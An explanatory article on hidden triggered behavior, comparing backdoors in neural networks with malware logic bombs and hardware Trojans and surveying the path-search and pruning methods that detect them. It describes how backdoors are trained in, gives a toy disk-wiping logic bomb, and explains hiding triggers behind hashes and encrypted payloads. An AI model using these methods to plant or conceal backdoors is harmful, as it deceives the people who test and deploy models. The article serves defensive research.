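# Hidden triggered behavior on rarely used activation paths in neural networks

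## Program paths, activation patterns and hidden triggers

A neural network's behavior depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network does well on example data. Whoever controls the training can also plant a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger is an input feature or condition, such as a sticker on a traffic sign, a rare phrase in a text, or a particular value in a column of a table. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes the attack as implanting a rule in the model that produces the attacker's chosen output when the trigger is present and leaves behavior unchanged on clean data, meaning ordinary inputs without the trigger. What the network does once triggered is called the payload, a term borrowed from malware.

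Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, reproduced a typical case, a face-recognition backdoor whose trigger is one particular pair of sunglasses. They took photographs of 1,283 people, superimposed the sunglasses on the faces of 180 of them, and relabeled those 180 as a single target person. The network trained on this mixture recognized clean faces with 97.8% accuracy, so a customer who tested it only on clean photographs would see no sign of the backdoor. It also identified every wearer of the sunglasses as the target, an attack success rate of 100%. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the hidden behavior appears, though the exact formula varies with the payload. For a traffic-sign backdoor whose payload is any wrong answer, Liu and colleagues use one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered signs to accuracy on clean ones, and get 99.2%.

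*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) formulates the attacker's aim as an optimization problem in which one set of weights must match an unpoisoned model on clean data and predict the target class whenever the trigger is present. Some triggers overwrite a feature, such as a network port number set to a value that makes an intrusion detector always classify the traffic as benign. Others add a pattern to the existing values, such as a sine wave added to a sequence of bitrates.

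### Paths in programs

Programmers hid behavior behind conditions long before anyone did it with neural networks. A logic bomb is malicious code that runs only when a narrow condition holds. *TriggerZoo* (Samhi, Bissyandé and Klein, 2022) gives an Android example. One `if` statement checks whether the phone is on a Russian mobile network, and a second checks whether it has at least two cameras. The app takes a photograph and sends it to a server only if both conditions hold. The camera check also excludes emulators, the simulated phones on which analysts run suspect apps, so an analyst's run is likely to show only the benign behavior.

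A logic bomb can be as short as three lines. Let `x1` and `x2` be numbers between 0 and 1:

```
s = x1 + x2
if s > 1.9:
    wipe_disk()
```

A path is the sequence of branches that one run takes through the code, and this program has two. The path condition is the set of constraints that an input must satisfy for the program to follow that path. Here it is x1 + x2 > 1.9 for the path that reaches the payload and x1 + x2 ≤ 1.9 for the path that skips it. Every input that satisfies a path's condition follows that path, so one path can stand for many real runs (*Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints*, 2020). The size of a path is the share of all inputs that satisfy its condition, which is also the chance that a random run takes it.

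Symbolic execution collects path conditions by running a program on unknowns instead of values. At a test c, the analysis follows both branches, adding c to the path condition on one side and "not c" on the other (Gopinath, Wang and colleagues, 2018, *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*). A constraint solver then looks for an input that satisfies the accumulated condition, or establishes that none exists, in which case no run can take the path. Bailey and Nicholas (2025), in *Symbolic Execution in Practice*, give the example of a function that doubles x and tests whether the result equals 12. The path condition is 2x = 12 and the solver returns x = 6, whereas a tester trying random values might take a long time to find it.

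Symbolic execution has two limitations. First, each test can double the number of paths, so n tests can give up to 2^n of them, as Bailey and Nicholas show with a routine that checks one input byte after another. Second, a tool can miss triggers that depend on values it doesn't treat as input. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *On Benchmarking the Capability of Symbolic Execution Tools with Logic Bombs*, include a bomb with the guard `pid == 4096`, where `pid` is the number that the operating system assigns to the running program. A tool that treats only the program's arguments as unknowns cannot solve for `pid`. An ordinary feed-forward network, in which data move in one direction from input to output, is easier to analyze in this respect because its output depends only on its input and its fixed weights.

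### Paths in networks

A neuron in such a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through an activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which returns its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise. The neuron is on when its output is above zero and off when its output is zero.

A ReLU can be written as an `if` statement. Gopinath and colleagues use this to translate a whole network into an ordinary program, in which each neuron becomes a loop that adds up its weighted inputs, followed by a test of whether the total exceeds zero. Each run of the program takes one branch per neuron. The activation pattern for an input is the list of which ReLU neurons are on and which are off, and it corresponds to a path through the program.

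Once the pattern is fixed, the branching disappears. A neuron that is on passes its sum through unchanged, and a neuron that is off contributes nothing. For a network with one hidden layer, where neuron i has weights w_i and bias b_i and feeds the output with weight v_i, the output is

f(x) = c + Σ v_i (w_i · x + b_i), summed over the neurons that are on,

and this is a linear function of the input x plus a constant. With more layers the same substitution works layer by layer. The path condition is equally plain: w_i · x + b_i > 0 for each neuron that is on, and ≤ 0 for each that is off. In deeper layers the inequality involves the linear expression that the earlier part of the pattern yields. The path condition of a ReLU network is therefore a list of linear inequalities, one per neuron.

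Inputs that produce the same activation pattern form an activation region. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove that every such region is convex, so the straight line between any two inputs in a region stays inside it. *REALM* (2026), a method for explaining networks, merges these regions into a small number of approximately linear regimes because there are too many regions to give a useful explanation.

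The number of activation patterns a network can produce depends heavily on its number of inputs. In principle, n neurons allow 2^n patterns, but most of these can be impossible for any input to trigger, like program paths whose conditions contradict each other. Hanin and Rolnick study activation regions, which are sets of inputs that share a pattern. They show that, under mild assumptions on the weights, the average number of regions per unit volume is at most about (Tn)^d / d!, where d is the number of inputs and T is a constant. Depth does not appear in this bound. When they counted regions on two-dimensional slices through the input space of digit classifiers, they found roughly n^2 / 2, and the count changed little during training. For three layers of 20 neurons, that makes about 1,800 regions on a slice, compared with 2^60 possible patterns in principle. However, when a network has fewer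 neurons than inputs, which can easily happen with images, their bound falls back to 2^n.

The analogy with programs is loose in two ways. An `if` statement can separate two unrelated behaviors, but a ReLU network is continuous, so the linear functions on either side of a border between activation regions agree at that border. Different activation patterns can also give the same linear function, as many patterns of the other neurons do when a whole layer is off. This is why Hanin and Rolnick distinguish activation regions from linear regions.

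Høyheim and colleagues use the word "path" differently. Their active path is a chain of weights that runs from one input feature, through neurons that are on, to the output. One activation pattern contains many such chains. Their method also needs activation functions made of straight pieces. With smooth activation functions, the on/off pattern is an approximation at best.

### A backdoor with one hidden neuron

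The three-line logic bomb has an almost exact twin among networks. Take two inputs between 0 and 1 and the output

f(x1, x2) = x1 − x2 − 40 · ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.9),

and let a positive output mean "accept" and a negative one "reject". The honest rule is x1 − x2: accept when the first input is larger. (The inputs are never negative, so this part could itself run through two ReLU neurons that are always on.) The remaining neuron is the backdoor, and it is on exactly when x1 + x2 > 1.9, the path condition of the logic bomb.

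At the input (1, 0.95) the honest rule gives +0.05. The inputs sum to 1.95, so the hidden neuron outputs 0.05, which the weight of 40 turns into 2. The output is 0.05 − 2 = −1.95, so the network rejects an input that the honest rule accepts. With the neuron off, the network computes x1 − x2; with the neuron on, it computes 76 − 39·x1 − 41·x2. The two formulas give the same value along the line x1 + x2 = 1.9, so the payload's effect grows gradually from zero as inputs move past that line. At (1, 0.901) the neuron is already on, but the output is 0.099 − 0.04 = 0.059 and the network still accepts the input. Of the points in the triggered corner that the honest rule would accept, the network rejects 40 in 41, an attack success rate of 97.6%. A weight larger than 40 would push the rate closer to 100%.

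Let u1 = 1 − x1 and u2 = 1 − x2 be the distances from 1. The path condition becomes u1 + u2 < 0.1, which describes a right triangle with two sides of length 0.1 and area 0.005. Uniform random inputs therefore land in this corner and turn the hidden neuron on once in 200 tries on average, so a tester who tries a thousand of them will almost surely turn it on.

The same construction with more inputs is much harder to hit. Let the neuron respond to k inputs and turn on only when their sum exceeds k − 0.1, so that all of them must be close to 1. The distances from 1 now fill a corner of a k-dimensional cube, with volume

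0.1^k / k!.

This is about 1.7 in 10,000 for k = 3, 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ for k = 5, and about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ for k = 10. In that last case, a tester trying a billion random inputs per second would wait a little over a year on average. Ten inputs is also few compared with the 784 pixels in the digit images that Gopinath and colleagues worked on.

Random testing fails here because it doesn't use the information in the weights. Outside the corner, the output is exactly x1 − x2, so neither its value nor its slope reveals the trigger. The neuron's sum before the ReLU does, because it is −0.9 at (0.5, 0.5) and rises as either input rises. Anyone who can read that sum can find the corner by following the increase. A constraint solver can find it even more easily, since the path condition is a single linear inequality. Real networks are harder because we don't know in advance which neuron to examine. A trained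 network has thousands or millions of neurons, and many are off on any given input for harmless reasons.

The uniform distribution is also a simplifying assumption. Photographs and sentences fill a tiny, irregular part of the space of possible inputs, so a region can take up a sizable share of that space and still contain no clean data. From here on, "rare" means rare on clean data.

### Three ways for a trigger to be rare

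A trigger must, almost by definition, be rare on clean data, or the backdoor would show up in ordinary use. But a rare trigger doesn't necessarily take the network down a rare path. The difference is easiest to see with small networks that share the same clean data. Suppose x1 and x2 are two shares of a whole, so x1 + x2 = 1 on every clean input, and the triggered input is again (1, 0.95).

| What is rare | Network | On clean data | At (1, 0.95) | New on/off pattern? | Any neuron outside its clean range? |
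|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dormant neuron turns on | x1 − x2 − 40·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.9) | neuron always off | neuron outputs 0.05; output −1.95 | yes | yes |
| A combination of common neurons | 0.6 − ReLU(x1 − 0.5) − ReLU(x2 − 0.5) | never both on; output 0.1 to 0.6 | both on; output −0.35 | yes | no |
| The magnitude of a common neuron | 3 − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2) | neuron always on at 1; output 1 | neuron on at 1.95; output −0.9 | no | yes |

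A dormant neuron is one whose output is zero or near zero on clean data. A backdoor that uses dormant neurons is the kind that most resembles a logic bomb, and early experiments suggested that backdoors work this way. Liu and colleagues confirmed, for face and speech recognition, an earlier finding that triggers activate neurons that are inactive on clean inputs.

A combination of activations can be rare even when each neuron in it is often on. *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (2018) describes a way to measure how many combinations a test set covers. A pair of neurons has four possible states, (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and a test set covers the pair only if it produces all four. In a small example, four neurons form six pairs with 24 states, and the test inputs reach 20 of them. Untested behavior could occur in the other four. For 1,000 neurons there are close to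 two million pair states and 1.3 billion triple states, which is why *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey of such methods, notes that they require a lot of computation on large models.

False alarms are a bigger problem than computation for a search that flags every new activation pattern, because ordinary inputs often produce new patterns. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) recorded every on/off pattern that correctly classified training images produced in one late layer, then checked validation images against the record. In a digit classifier with 40 neurons in that layer, 7.66% of validation images produced an unseen pattern. For a stop-sign monitor on a quarter of the 84 neurons in a traffic-sign network, the figure was 32.92%. In both networks, only about one in ten of these images was misclassified.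 When the monitor also accepted patterns that differed from a recorded one in up to two neurons, the digit figure fell to 0.6%, so most of the new patterns differed from a recorded one by only one or two neurons. Neither network had a backdoor, so these would all have been false alarms in a backdoor search, and tracking more neurons would produce more of them. A rare pattern is much more informative when it involves a few neurons and changes the output than when it is merely new.

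A trigger that relies on unusual magnitude does not change the on/off pattern. The triggered input in the table's last row follows the same path as every clean input, so the network applies the same linear function, 3 − 2·x1 − 2·x2, but the result is a value that never occurs on clean data. Gopinath and colleagues produced a real example, though not with a backdoor. Using a solver constrained to keep the activation pattern exactly the same, they found a pixel in an image of a handwritten 3 that, when turned black, made the network answer 8. A search for unvisited patterns would miss such a case. To find it, testers would have to check the outputs within a path they have already visited.

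Recording each neuron's range of values catches an unusual magnitude. In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) note each neuron's lowest and highest output over the training data and call everything outside that interval the neuron's corner-case region. They found that existing test sets seldom reach these regions. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes both a monitor of this kind and one that stores on/off patterns. As the last two columns of the table show, the range check misses a rare combination of on/off states, because each neuron stays within its usual limits, and the pattern check misses an unusual magnitude. Both checks miss an unusual combination of values if each value is within its range and no neuron switches on or off.

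In *UNIT*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024) give evidence that activation magnitudes matter in trained networks. They took ResNet18 image classifiers backdoored by eleven different attacks and selected the 1% of neurons in one layer that contributed most to the answers on triggered images. In every backdoored network, these neurons had much larger values on 1,000 triggered images than on 1,000 clean ones. A clean network given a dummy trigger showed no gap, which matters because selecting neurons for their influence on triggered inputs could produce some gap by itself. The measurement cannot show which kind of rarity is involved, because a dormant neuron turning on and a busy neuron pushed to an extreme both produce a jump in value. But Cheng, Shen and colleagues also argue that the more advanced attacks rely on "hybrid neurons", which process both normal features and the trigger. The on/off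 description is probably much less useful for those neurons.

Høyheim and colleagues report something similar for tabular data, where triggers appeared as abnormally strong chains of weights. They add that strongly predictive, legitimate features look much the same, so someone who knows the data has to judge which is which. Samhi and colleagues describe a similar problem in Android apps, where a logic bomb is often a plain `if` with an odd condition and is hard to distinguish from an odd but legitimate one.

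Two empirical questions remain. The first is whether hidden behavior in trained networks lies on activation patterns that clean data rarely or never produces. The second is whether searching through patterns can distinguish that behavior from all the harmless patterns that are equally unfamiliar. Even if hidden behavior does lie on such patterns, a search may not find it. In the ten-input corner example, success depends on whether the searcher uses the weights.

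The available evidence comes from backdoors that researchers planted themselves using published recipes, because they must know the trigger to compute an attack success rate. They would not have this ground truth for a suspicious network from elsewhere, and we can learn little from their results about what a different attacker would build. For example, Liu and colleagues confirmed that triggers excite dormant neurons, then in the same paper changed the training recipe and produced backdoored networks in which clean and triggered inputs activate the same neurons.

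## How path search finds triggers in malware and hardware

Malware analysts faced hidden triggers long before researchers planted backdoors in neural networks. An analyst usually starts by running a suspicious program in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what the program does to files, system settings and the network. But each run follows only one path through the program. The Michelangelo virus delivers its payload only on March 6, so a run on any other day shows very little. The Kriz virus does damage only if the machine already has a file named KRIZED.TT6. Otherwise, it copies itself into the system folder and exits.

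Trying many sandbox settings is a poor way to find a trigger. *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware*, by Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues, gives the example of a worm that attacks a website at 10:06 on November 9. A year has 525,600 minutes, so even an analyst who already suspected the clock and set it at random would set off the attack only about once in half a million runs. Path search instead recovers the trigger from the program's four `if` statements, which compare the month, day, hour and minute with constants.

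### Taking the other side of a branch

Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, in *Exploring Multiple Execution Paths for Malware Analysis*, built a sandbox that goes back and tries the branches a run did not take. It attaches a label to each value the program reads from its surroundings, such as the current time, the contents of a file or the bytes of a network message. A copy of a labeled value gets the same label. The result of a calculation on a labeled value gets a new label, and the sandbox records the equation that links the two. Whenever an `if` statement tests a labeled value, the sandbox takes a snapshot of the program's memory and then lets the program carry on. They illustrate the rest with a program like this one:

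```
x = read_input()
if x > 0:
    if x < 2:
        print("ok")
exit()
```

Suppose the program reads 2. The test x > 0 succeeds, and the sandbox takes a snapshot and records the constraint. The test x < 2 fails, the sandbox takes another snapshot, and the program tries to exit. The sandbox blocks the exit, restores the latest snapshot and uses a constraint solver to find a value that satisfies both x > 0 and x < 2. The solver returns 1, the sandbox writes it into memory, and the program prints "ok". At the next attempt to exit, the sandbox restores the earlier snapshot, picks a value that is zero or negative, and follows the remaining branch. The analyst now has the program's behavior on every path and the condition that leads to each one.

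The sandbox uses the recorded equations to keep the program's memory consistent. For example, a program might read the text "00", convert it to a number and test whether the number is 82. If the sandbox changed only the number, the old text would stay in memory, and the program could then behave in a way that no real input would cause. The sandbox therefore solves the equations backwards and changes the text to "82" as well. It can do this only for linear equations. If the program scrambles the value with a bitwise operation or uses it to look up a table entry, the sandbox does not explore that branch.

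Moser and colleagues tested the system on 308 malware samples from 92 families, which an antivirus company had collected in the wild. Of these, 229 read at least one of the inputs that the sandbox labels, and 172 used such an input to decide which branch to take. Exploring alternative paths increased the amount of code that ran by more than 10% for 151 of the 308 samples (49%), and by more than 200% for 43 of those. The largest increase, more than 3,400%, came from a worm called Plexus.B. The worm runs its payload only if its file name contains "upu.exe", but the antivirus company had stored the sample under another name.

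The search also worked on bots, programs that wait for an operator's commands. Whenever a bot reads from the network, the sandbox returns labeled random characters instead of connecting it to its operator. The bot compares these characters with each command it knows, and each comparison gives the sandbox a command string to try. For a bot called rxBot, this shows which action each command triggers.

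These gains measure new code, much of which may be uninteresting. Many samples check for a marker that shows another copy is already running. If the sandbox makes the marker appear to exist, the program just exits. Moser and colleagues attribute most of the gains below 10% to such error paths.

### Solving for the trigger

In MineSweeper, a tool built by Brumley and colleagues, the user names the types of input that might hold the trigger, such as the clock or the network. If the user doesn't know, the tool lists the input sources that the program reads and prompts the user about each. MineSweeper then applies symbolic execution only to the chosen inputs and runs everything else on ordinary values.

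When the solver finds values that satisfy a path condition, MineSweeper adds the path to its list and later runs the original program with those values to see what the program does. If the solver runs out of time or memory, MineSweeper moves on to another path. It explores new branches before repeated passes through a loop.

Brumley and colleagues report results for four programs:

| Program | Trigger that MineSweeper found | Branches that depend on the trigger input | Total time |
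|---|---|---|---|
| MyDoom, an email worm | attacks on February 1 and 3, 2004; stops spreading on February 12 | 11 | 28 min |
| NetSky, an email worm | February 26, 2004, between 6 and 9 a.m. | 6 | 9 min |
| Perfect Keylogger, which records keystrokes | a preset text in the title of the current window | 2 | 2 min |
| TFN, a remotely controlled attack tool | command values in network messages | 14 | 21 min |

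The times were short because, as the third column shows, only a handful of branches in each program depended on the trigger input. MineSweeper also had to run very few instructions symbolically, at most about one in 20,000. Mixing ordinary and symbolic execution helps this much only because most of a malware program has nothing to do with its trigger.

The keylogger searches the window title for its preset text with a standard library function. The function compares the two texts one character at a time, and each comparison is a branch, so MineSweeper made very slow progress until its developers replaced the function with a short formula for its overall effect. The sandbox that Moser and colleagues built uses a similar shortcut. When it recognizes a text comparison, it tries one path where the texts match and one where they differ at the first character, and skips the partial matches.

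Brumley and colleagues confirmed that MineSweeper found all the trigger-based behavior already known in these programs, and for the two worms they could compare the dates it found with a security company's advisories. The check is solid but covers only four programs whose triggered behavior analysts had worked out by hand.

### What happens on 21,000 samples

Botacin ran a much harder test in *Fuzzing and Symbolic Execution for Multipath Malware Tracing*. He used an unfiltered collection of about 21,000 malware samples that an incident-response team had gathered from infected users' machines between 2012 and 2020. About half were packed, meaning their code unpacks itself only when the program runs. He implemented one representative of each search technique and applied them all to the same samples, for a total of more than 21 million runs over a year.

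Two of the techniques, fuzzing and forced execution, don't solve path conditions. Fuzzing randomly changes the information the operating system gives the program. Forced execution makes a program take an internal path without finding an input that leads there. At a branch, the tool jumps to the chosen side regardless of the comparison's result.

| Technique | Samples it could analyze | Samples with an additional path | Typical time |
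|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated ordinary runs | 100% | 62% | 5 min per path |
| Fuzzing | 100% | 100% | 5 min per path |
| Forced execution | 100% | 100% | 5 min per path |
| Symbolic execution | 10% | 1.5% | 7 hours per sample |
| Concolic testing | 10% | 1.5% | 84 min per sample |

Pure symbolic execution produced nothing useful for 88.5% of the samples. Packing was one obstacle, and speed was another, as the symbolic engine ran about 226,000 instructions per second, compared with 21 million in ordinary execution. Concolic testing, which alternates real runs with symbolic execution, should handle packing better because a real run can unpack the program first, but the engines originally supported fewer than 1% of the Windows functions that the samples called. Botacin automatically generated simple stand-ins for the missing functions, but a third of the runs still ended because a stand-in left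 the program in an inconsistent state.

The concolic figures need some caution. Botacin writes that concolic testing handled every sample packed with UPX, a common packer, and by his count those samples make up at least a quarter of the collection, which is hard to reconcile with the 10% figure. He also built simplified versions of each technique, so a specialized tool might do better. Even so, the gap in results between forcing a branch and solving for an input that reaches it is too wide for these issues to explain.

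Forced execution reached about three times as much code as fuzzing, but the number of runs needed to try every path doubles with each successive two-way branch. Botacin allowed 1,024 runs per sample, enough to try every combination of only ten such branches. Steering the search toward new code had limited benefit. In one sample, code coverage almost doubled twice without revealing any new sequence of system calls, because the search had entered error-handling code.

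His results also give context for the 49% from Moser and colleagues, although the percentages aren't directly comparable because the two studies used different samples. Forced execution increased code coverage by more than 10% in about 82% of Botacin's samples, but he estimates that only 3% of samples have paths that reveal something new to a defender, such as another network address. Nearly every program in his collection has code that an ordinary run misses, but few hide anything in it. A search through a neural network's activation patterns is likely to face the same imbalance, as the false alarms from ordinary digit and traffic-sign images suggest.

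### Recognizing hidden code without reaching it

If reaching a hidden branch takes a lot of computation, one alternative is to recognize the code behind it. Milani Comparetti, Salvaneschi and colleagues do this with REANIMATOR, a system described in *Identifying Dormant Functionality in Malware Programs*. It relies on malware authors copying each other's code. When one sample sends spam in a sandbox, REANIMATOR traces which instructions prepared the messages and stores the structure of that code. It then looks for the same structure in other samples, including in parts that never ran.

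Milani Comparetti and colleagues extracted ten such models from four samples and applied six of them to 10,238 bots. In ordinary sandbox runs, none of the bots tried to shut down another process, which malware typically does to disable antivirus software. REANIMATOR found code for it in 400 of them. It also found code for recording keystrokes in 293, and the sandbox had again found none. Checking each bot took about a quarter of a second. The models matched none of 1,949 ordinary Windows system files, so false alarms on harmless software seem to be rare.

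The method finds only behavior that analysts have already seen elsewhere in roughly the same form. Ordinary runs detected more cases of bots opening a back door on the infected machine, 2,014 against 636, because one model captures only one way of writing the behavior. In a test of ten bots, changing the compiler version made no difference, but five of the six models stopped matching when Milani Comparetti and colleagues rebuilt the bots with another company's compiler. REANIMATOR also doesn't reveal the trigger, so an analyst learns that a bot can send spam but not which command makes it do so.

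BDHunter, a later tool, instead looks for dispatchers, the code that decides what a program does next. In bots such as rxBot, the dispatcher compares each incoming command with a list of expected values and runs the matching routine. Dispatchers have a recognizable structure whatever the routines do. BDHunter's top 20 candidates included 77.4% of the dispatchers, so an analyst or a path-search tool can start from a few places rather than search the whole program.

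### A guarded branch may be harmless

All of these methods start with a program presumed to be malicious and search for what it hides. An app store has to determine whether an unfamiliar app hides anything, and most apps don't. *TriggerScope*, by Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues, addresses this problem by focusing more on the guard than on the payload. The tool analyzes an Android app without running it, using symbolic execution to find conditions that involve the time, the phone's location or incoming text messages. It treats a condition as suspicious if it is very narrow, such as a comparison with a fixed date, and flags the app if a suspicious condition controls a sensitive operation.

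Fratantonio and colleagues collected 9,582 apps from Google's store that use the time, location or text messages, and could analyze about 9,300 of them within an hour each. Looking only for conditions on these inputs would have flagged 1,386 harmless apps. Keeping only suspicious conditions reduced this to 462, requiring a sensitive operation reduced it to 117, and final filters left 35, a false-positive rate of 0.38%. The tool also flagged all 14 apps in a test set with known logic bombs, but only three of these came from real attacks. A team working for a US defense research agency had written the other 11 to test detection tools.

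All 35 flagged apps contained a narrow trigger, but most of the triggers looked legitimate. One app displays "Welcome to Yamagata Station!" when the phone is near that station in Japan. An attacker could use the same kind of check to activate malicious code when a soldier enters a war zone. Two apps contained something like a backdoor controlled by text messages, but Fratantonio and colleagues counted even these as false positives. They add that exploring more paths would not settle such cases, because a tool can't recognize behavior that doesn't belong without a detailed description of what the app is supposed to do.

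A later study did not reproduce the tool's low false-positive rate. Samhi and Bartel (2021), in *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps*, rebuilt the tool from its published description because the original was unavailable, and ran it on 508,122 apps. It finished analyzing about 80% of them and flagged 99,651. They estimated the false-positive rate at more than 17%. About 98% of the flagged triggers involved the time, which programs check for many ordinary reasons, such as expiry dates.

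Samhi and Bartel could only lower the rate to about 0.3% by using aggressive filters or making changes such as dropping 90% of the operations that the tool counts as sensitive, and either approach makes it miss many more logic bombs. Their version differs from the original, although they report that the original developers saw no significant problem with its design. The rate greatly affects how long it takes to check apps by hand. Fratantonio and colleagues spent about ten minutes on each app when they checked by hand for missed triggers. At that pace, one person would need about eight years of full-time work to check 99,651 apps. At a rate of 0.38% on the same collection, the work would take about two months.

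Botacin found no generally accepted way to tell that a path found by a search is malicious. Someone searching a program for bugs knows when to stop because the program crashes, but successful malware usually doesn't crash. Some tools treat any path that contacts a web server as malicious, which works for only one kind of malware.

### Rare branches in hardware

Chip designers face a similar threat. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a circuit that stays inactive until a rare combination of signals occurs. Designers describe circuits in languages that look much like program code, with `if` statements and assignments, and they often buy parts of a design from other companies. They test a design by simulating it on many inputs, so a Trojan's author tries to choose a trigger that the simulations won't hit.

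Researchers at the University of Florida have used concolic testing to search for hardware Trojans. They assume that the Trojan sits behind a rare branch, one that ordinary simulation seldom or never takes. These branches give the search a list of targets, which most malware analysts lack. The tester simulates the design to identify the rare branches, then steers towards each one. After a run, a solver looks for inputs that would turn the next run towards the target, and the simulator tries them.

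Path search can beat random simulation when a trigger depends on rare input values. If a Trojan activates when a 32-bit input equals one secret value, a simulator trying a million random inputs per second would find it after about 72 minutes on average. If the Trojan instead waits for two secret values in successive clock cycles, the average wait grows to more than 500,000 years. A solver needs only two equations, each of which sets an input equal to a constant. However, the inputs at each clock cycle are separate unknowns, so the problem grows with the length of the sequence. If a Trojan counts four billion clock cycles before it activates, the path to activation is four billion cycles long, even though the condition is simple.

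Rare branches also have legitimate uses, such as handling errors, so after activating one, the tester still has to check whether the circuit's behavior matches its specification. The threat model excludes Trojans that change the circuit without adding a rare branch.

### Where path search fails

The number of paths doubles at each branch, which limits path search even when nobody tries to obstruct it. Moser and colleagues allowed 100 seconds per sample, and 42% of their samples still had unexplored paths. Samples needed 32 snapshots on average, but one needed 1,210. A malware author can deliberately worsen this by adding many pointless branches that depend on the input. Moser and colleagues suggest treating a sudden explosion of branches as a warning sign in itself.

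No tool can find every trigger in every program, even in principle, because a trigger could depend on whether an arbitrary computation finishes, which no general procedure can decide. Brumley and colleagues point out that a tool can still work on the programs that occur in practice. The limit matters even less for a feed-forward neural network, which always finishes after a fixed number of steps, and the difficulty there is the amount of computation.

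The most effective deliberate defense is to hide the trigger behind a hash function. Such a function turns any input into a short string of bits, and is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Brumley and colleagues give this example:

```
if SHA1(x) == y:
    ddos()
```

Here `SHA1` is a hash function, `y` is a stored constant and `ddos()` launches an attack on a website. The path condition is easy to write down, but solving it means finding an input that hashes to `y`, because the program stores only the trigger's hash.

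Forced execution gets around part of this defense. An analyst can skip the comparison and run `ddos()` directly, which shows what the payload does but not when it would run. A malware author can prevent this by encrypting the payload with a key computed from the trigger. The program then contains neither the trigger nor readable code for the payload, and forcing the branch makes the machine run meaningless bytes. Cryptographic backdoors in neural networks use a similar idea.

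The easier a trigger is to guess, the less hashing protects it. An analyst who suspects that the trigger is a particular minute of the year can hash all 525,600 possibilities in well under a second. Hashing also works best for exact matches. A condition such as "any date after August 15" has no single value to hash, so the malware author has to store a hash for every date or change the condition.

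### Conditions behind the successes

Path search worked well on programs that met most of these conditions, which also give a basis for comparison with neural networks:

- The analyst knew where the trigger could enter. MineSweeper asks the user to choose the inputs, and Fratantonio and colleagues covered only the time, location and text messages. A trigger that arrives by another route, such as the name of a Wi-Fi network, would escape their tool.
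- Few branches depended on the trigger input. MineSweeper's four programs had between 2 and 14 such branches, and almost everything else could run normally. In a ReLU network, by contrast, the on/off state of nearly every neuron can depend on the input, so there is little to set aside.
- The conditions were easy to solve. They compared a date, a number or a text with a constant. Hashes, and even ordinary bitwise operations in the sandbox that Moser and colleagues built, were enough to block the search.
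- The payload was separate from the rest of the program and easy to recognize. A worm that floods a website with traffic leaves no doubt about its purpose. Where the payload resembled normal behavior, as in many Android apps, the tools found the guard and a person had to judge it.
- The analyst could confirm the result by running the program with the solved trigger. Forced execution lacks this check, because it can push a program down a path that no input reaches.
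- The attacker had not prepared for path search. NetSky and MyDoom were packed to hinder people who read the code, but once unpacked they compared the date with plain constants. Botacin notes that techniques for defeating symbolic execution already exist but are not yet common in real malware, probably because few defenders use it.

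## Activity on clean and triggered inputs, and what pruning removes

An attacker who could design a network freely could build a backdoor by combining three smaller networks. One would give the normal answers, one would give the attacker's answers, and a third would detect the trigger and choose between them, like an `if` statement with a network on each branch. In practice the customer usually sets the number of layers and neurons, so *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) tested whether one ordinary network could learn the same behavior from poisoned training data. It could, and the trained network contained something close to a separate branch.

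### Neurons that respond only to the trigger

Gu and colleagues first attacked a classifier for handwritten digits. The trigger was one or more bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the clean images. In one version of the attack, the trigger made the network answer with the next digit up. The network gave the attacker's answer on more than 99% of triggered images and made no more errors on clean images than a normally trained one. They then plotted the filters in its first layer, the small grids of weights that a convolutional network slides across an image. Some filters appeared to recognize only the trigger.

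The second example was a network that finds and classifies US traffic signs. The trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and the payload was a randomly chosen wrong answer. This time no first-layer filter was devoted to the trigger. Gu and colleagues think this is partly because the signs appear at many sizes and angles, so the network may build its trigger detector over several layers. They then calculated the difference between each neuron's average output on clean images and on triggered ones in the last convolutional layer. Three groups of neurons stood out, and Gu and colleagues report that these were active if and only if the trigger was present and that the trigger did not affect any of the others.

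Gu and colleagues also tested whether the three groups matter when a customer downloads the backdoored US network, keeps its convolutional layers, and retrains the remaining layers from scratch on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The resulting network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly but only 61.6% of triggered ones. A network built the same way from a clean US model scored 72.7% and 70.2%. When they multiplied the incoming weights of the three groups by 20 before handing over the backdoored network, accuracy on triggered Swedish signs fell to 45.1%, so these neurons carry the backdoor's effect.

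Accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9% to 68.3%, and to 59.4% with a factor of 100. This matters for the comparison with a logic bomb because it shows that some clean Swedish signs turned these neurons on, at least after their incoming weights were scaled up. Scaling those weights has no effect on an image that leaves the neuron off both before and after. The neurons' low average activation on clean data can hide this, because a neuron that responds to one clean image in a thousand has an average close to zero.

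Gu and colleagues suggested that a defender could look for sections of a network that never activate during validation and inspect what they do, much as a tester might look for code that no test has run.

### Deleting the quiet neurons

Liu and colleagues, two of whom had worked on *BadNets*, turned this idea into a defense. After confirming the finding on the sunglasses backdoor and on a speech network, they reasoned that a defender could simply delete the neurons that clean data does not use. Their pruning defense has three steps:

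1. Run the network on clean validation data and record each neuron's average output.
2. Delete the neuron with the lowest average, then measure accuracy on clean data.
3. Repeat with the next lowest, and stop when accuracy falls below a limit chosen in advance.

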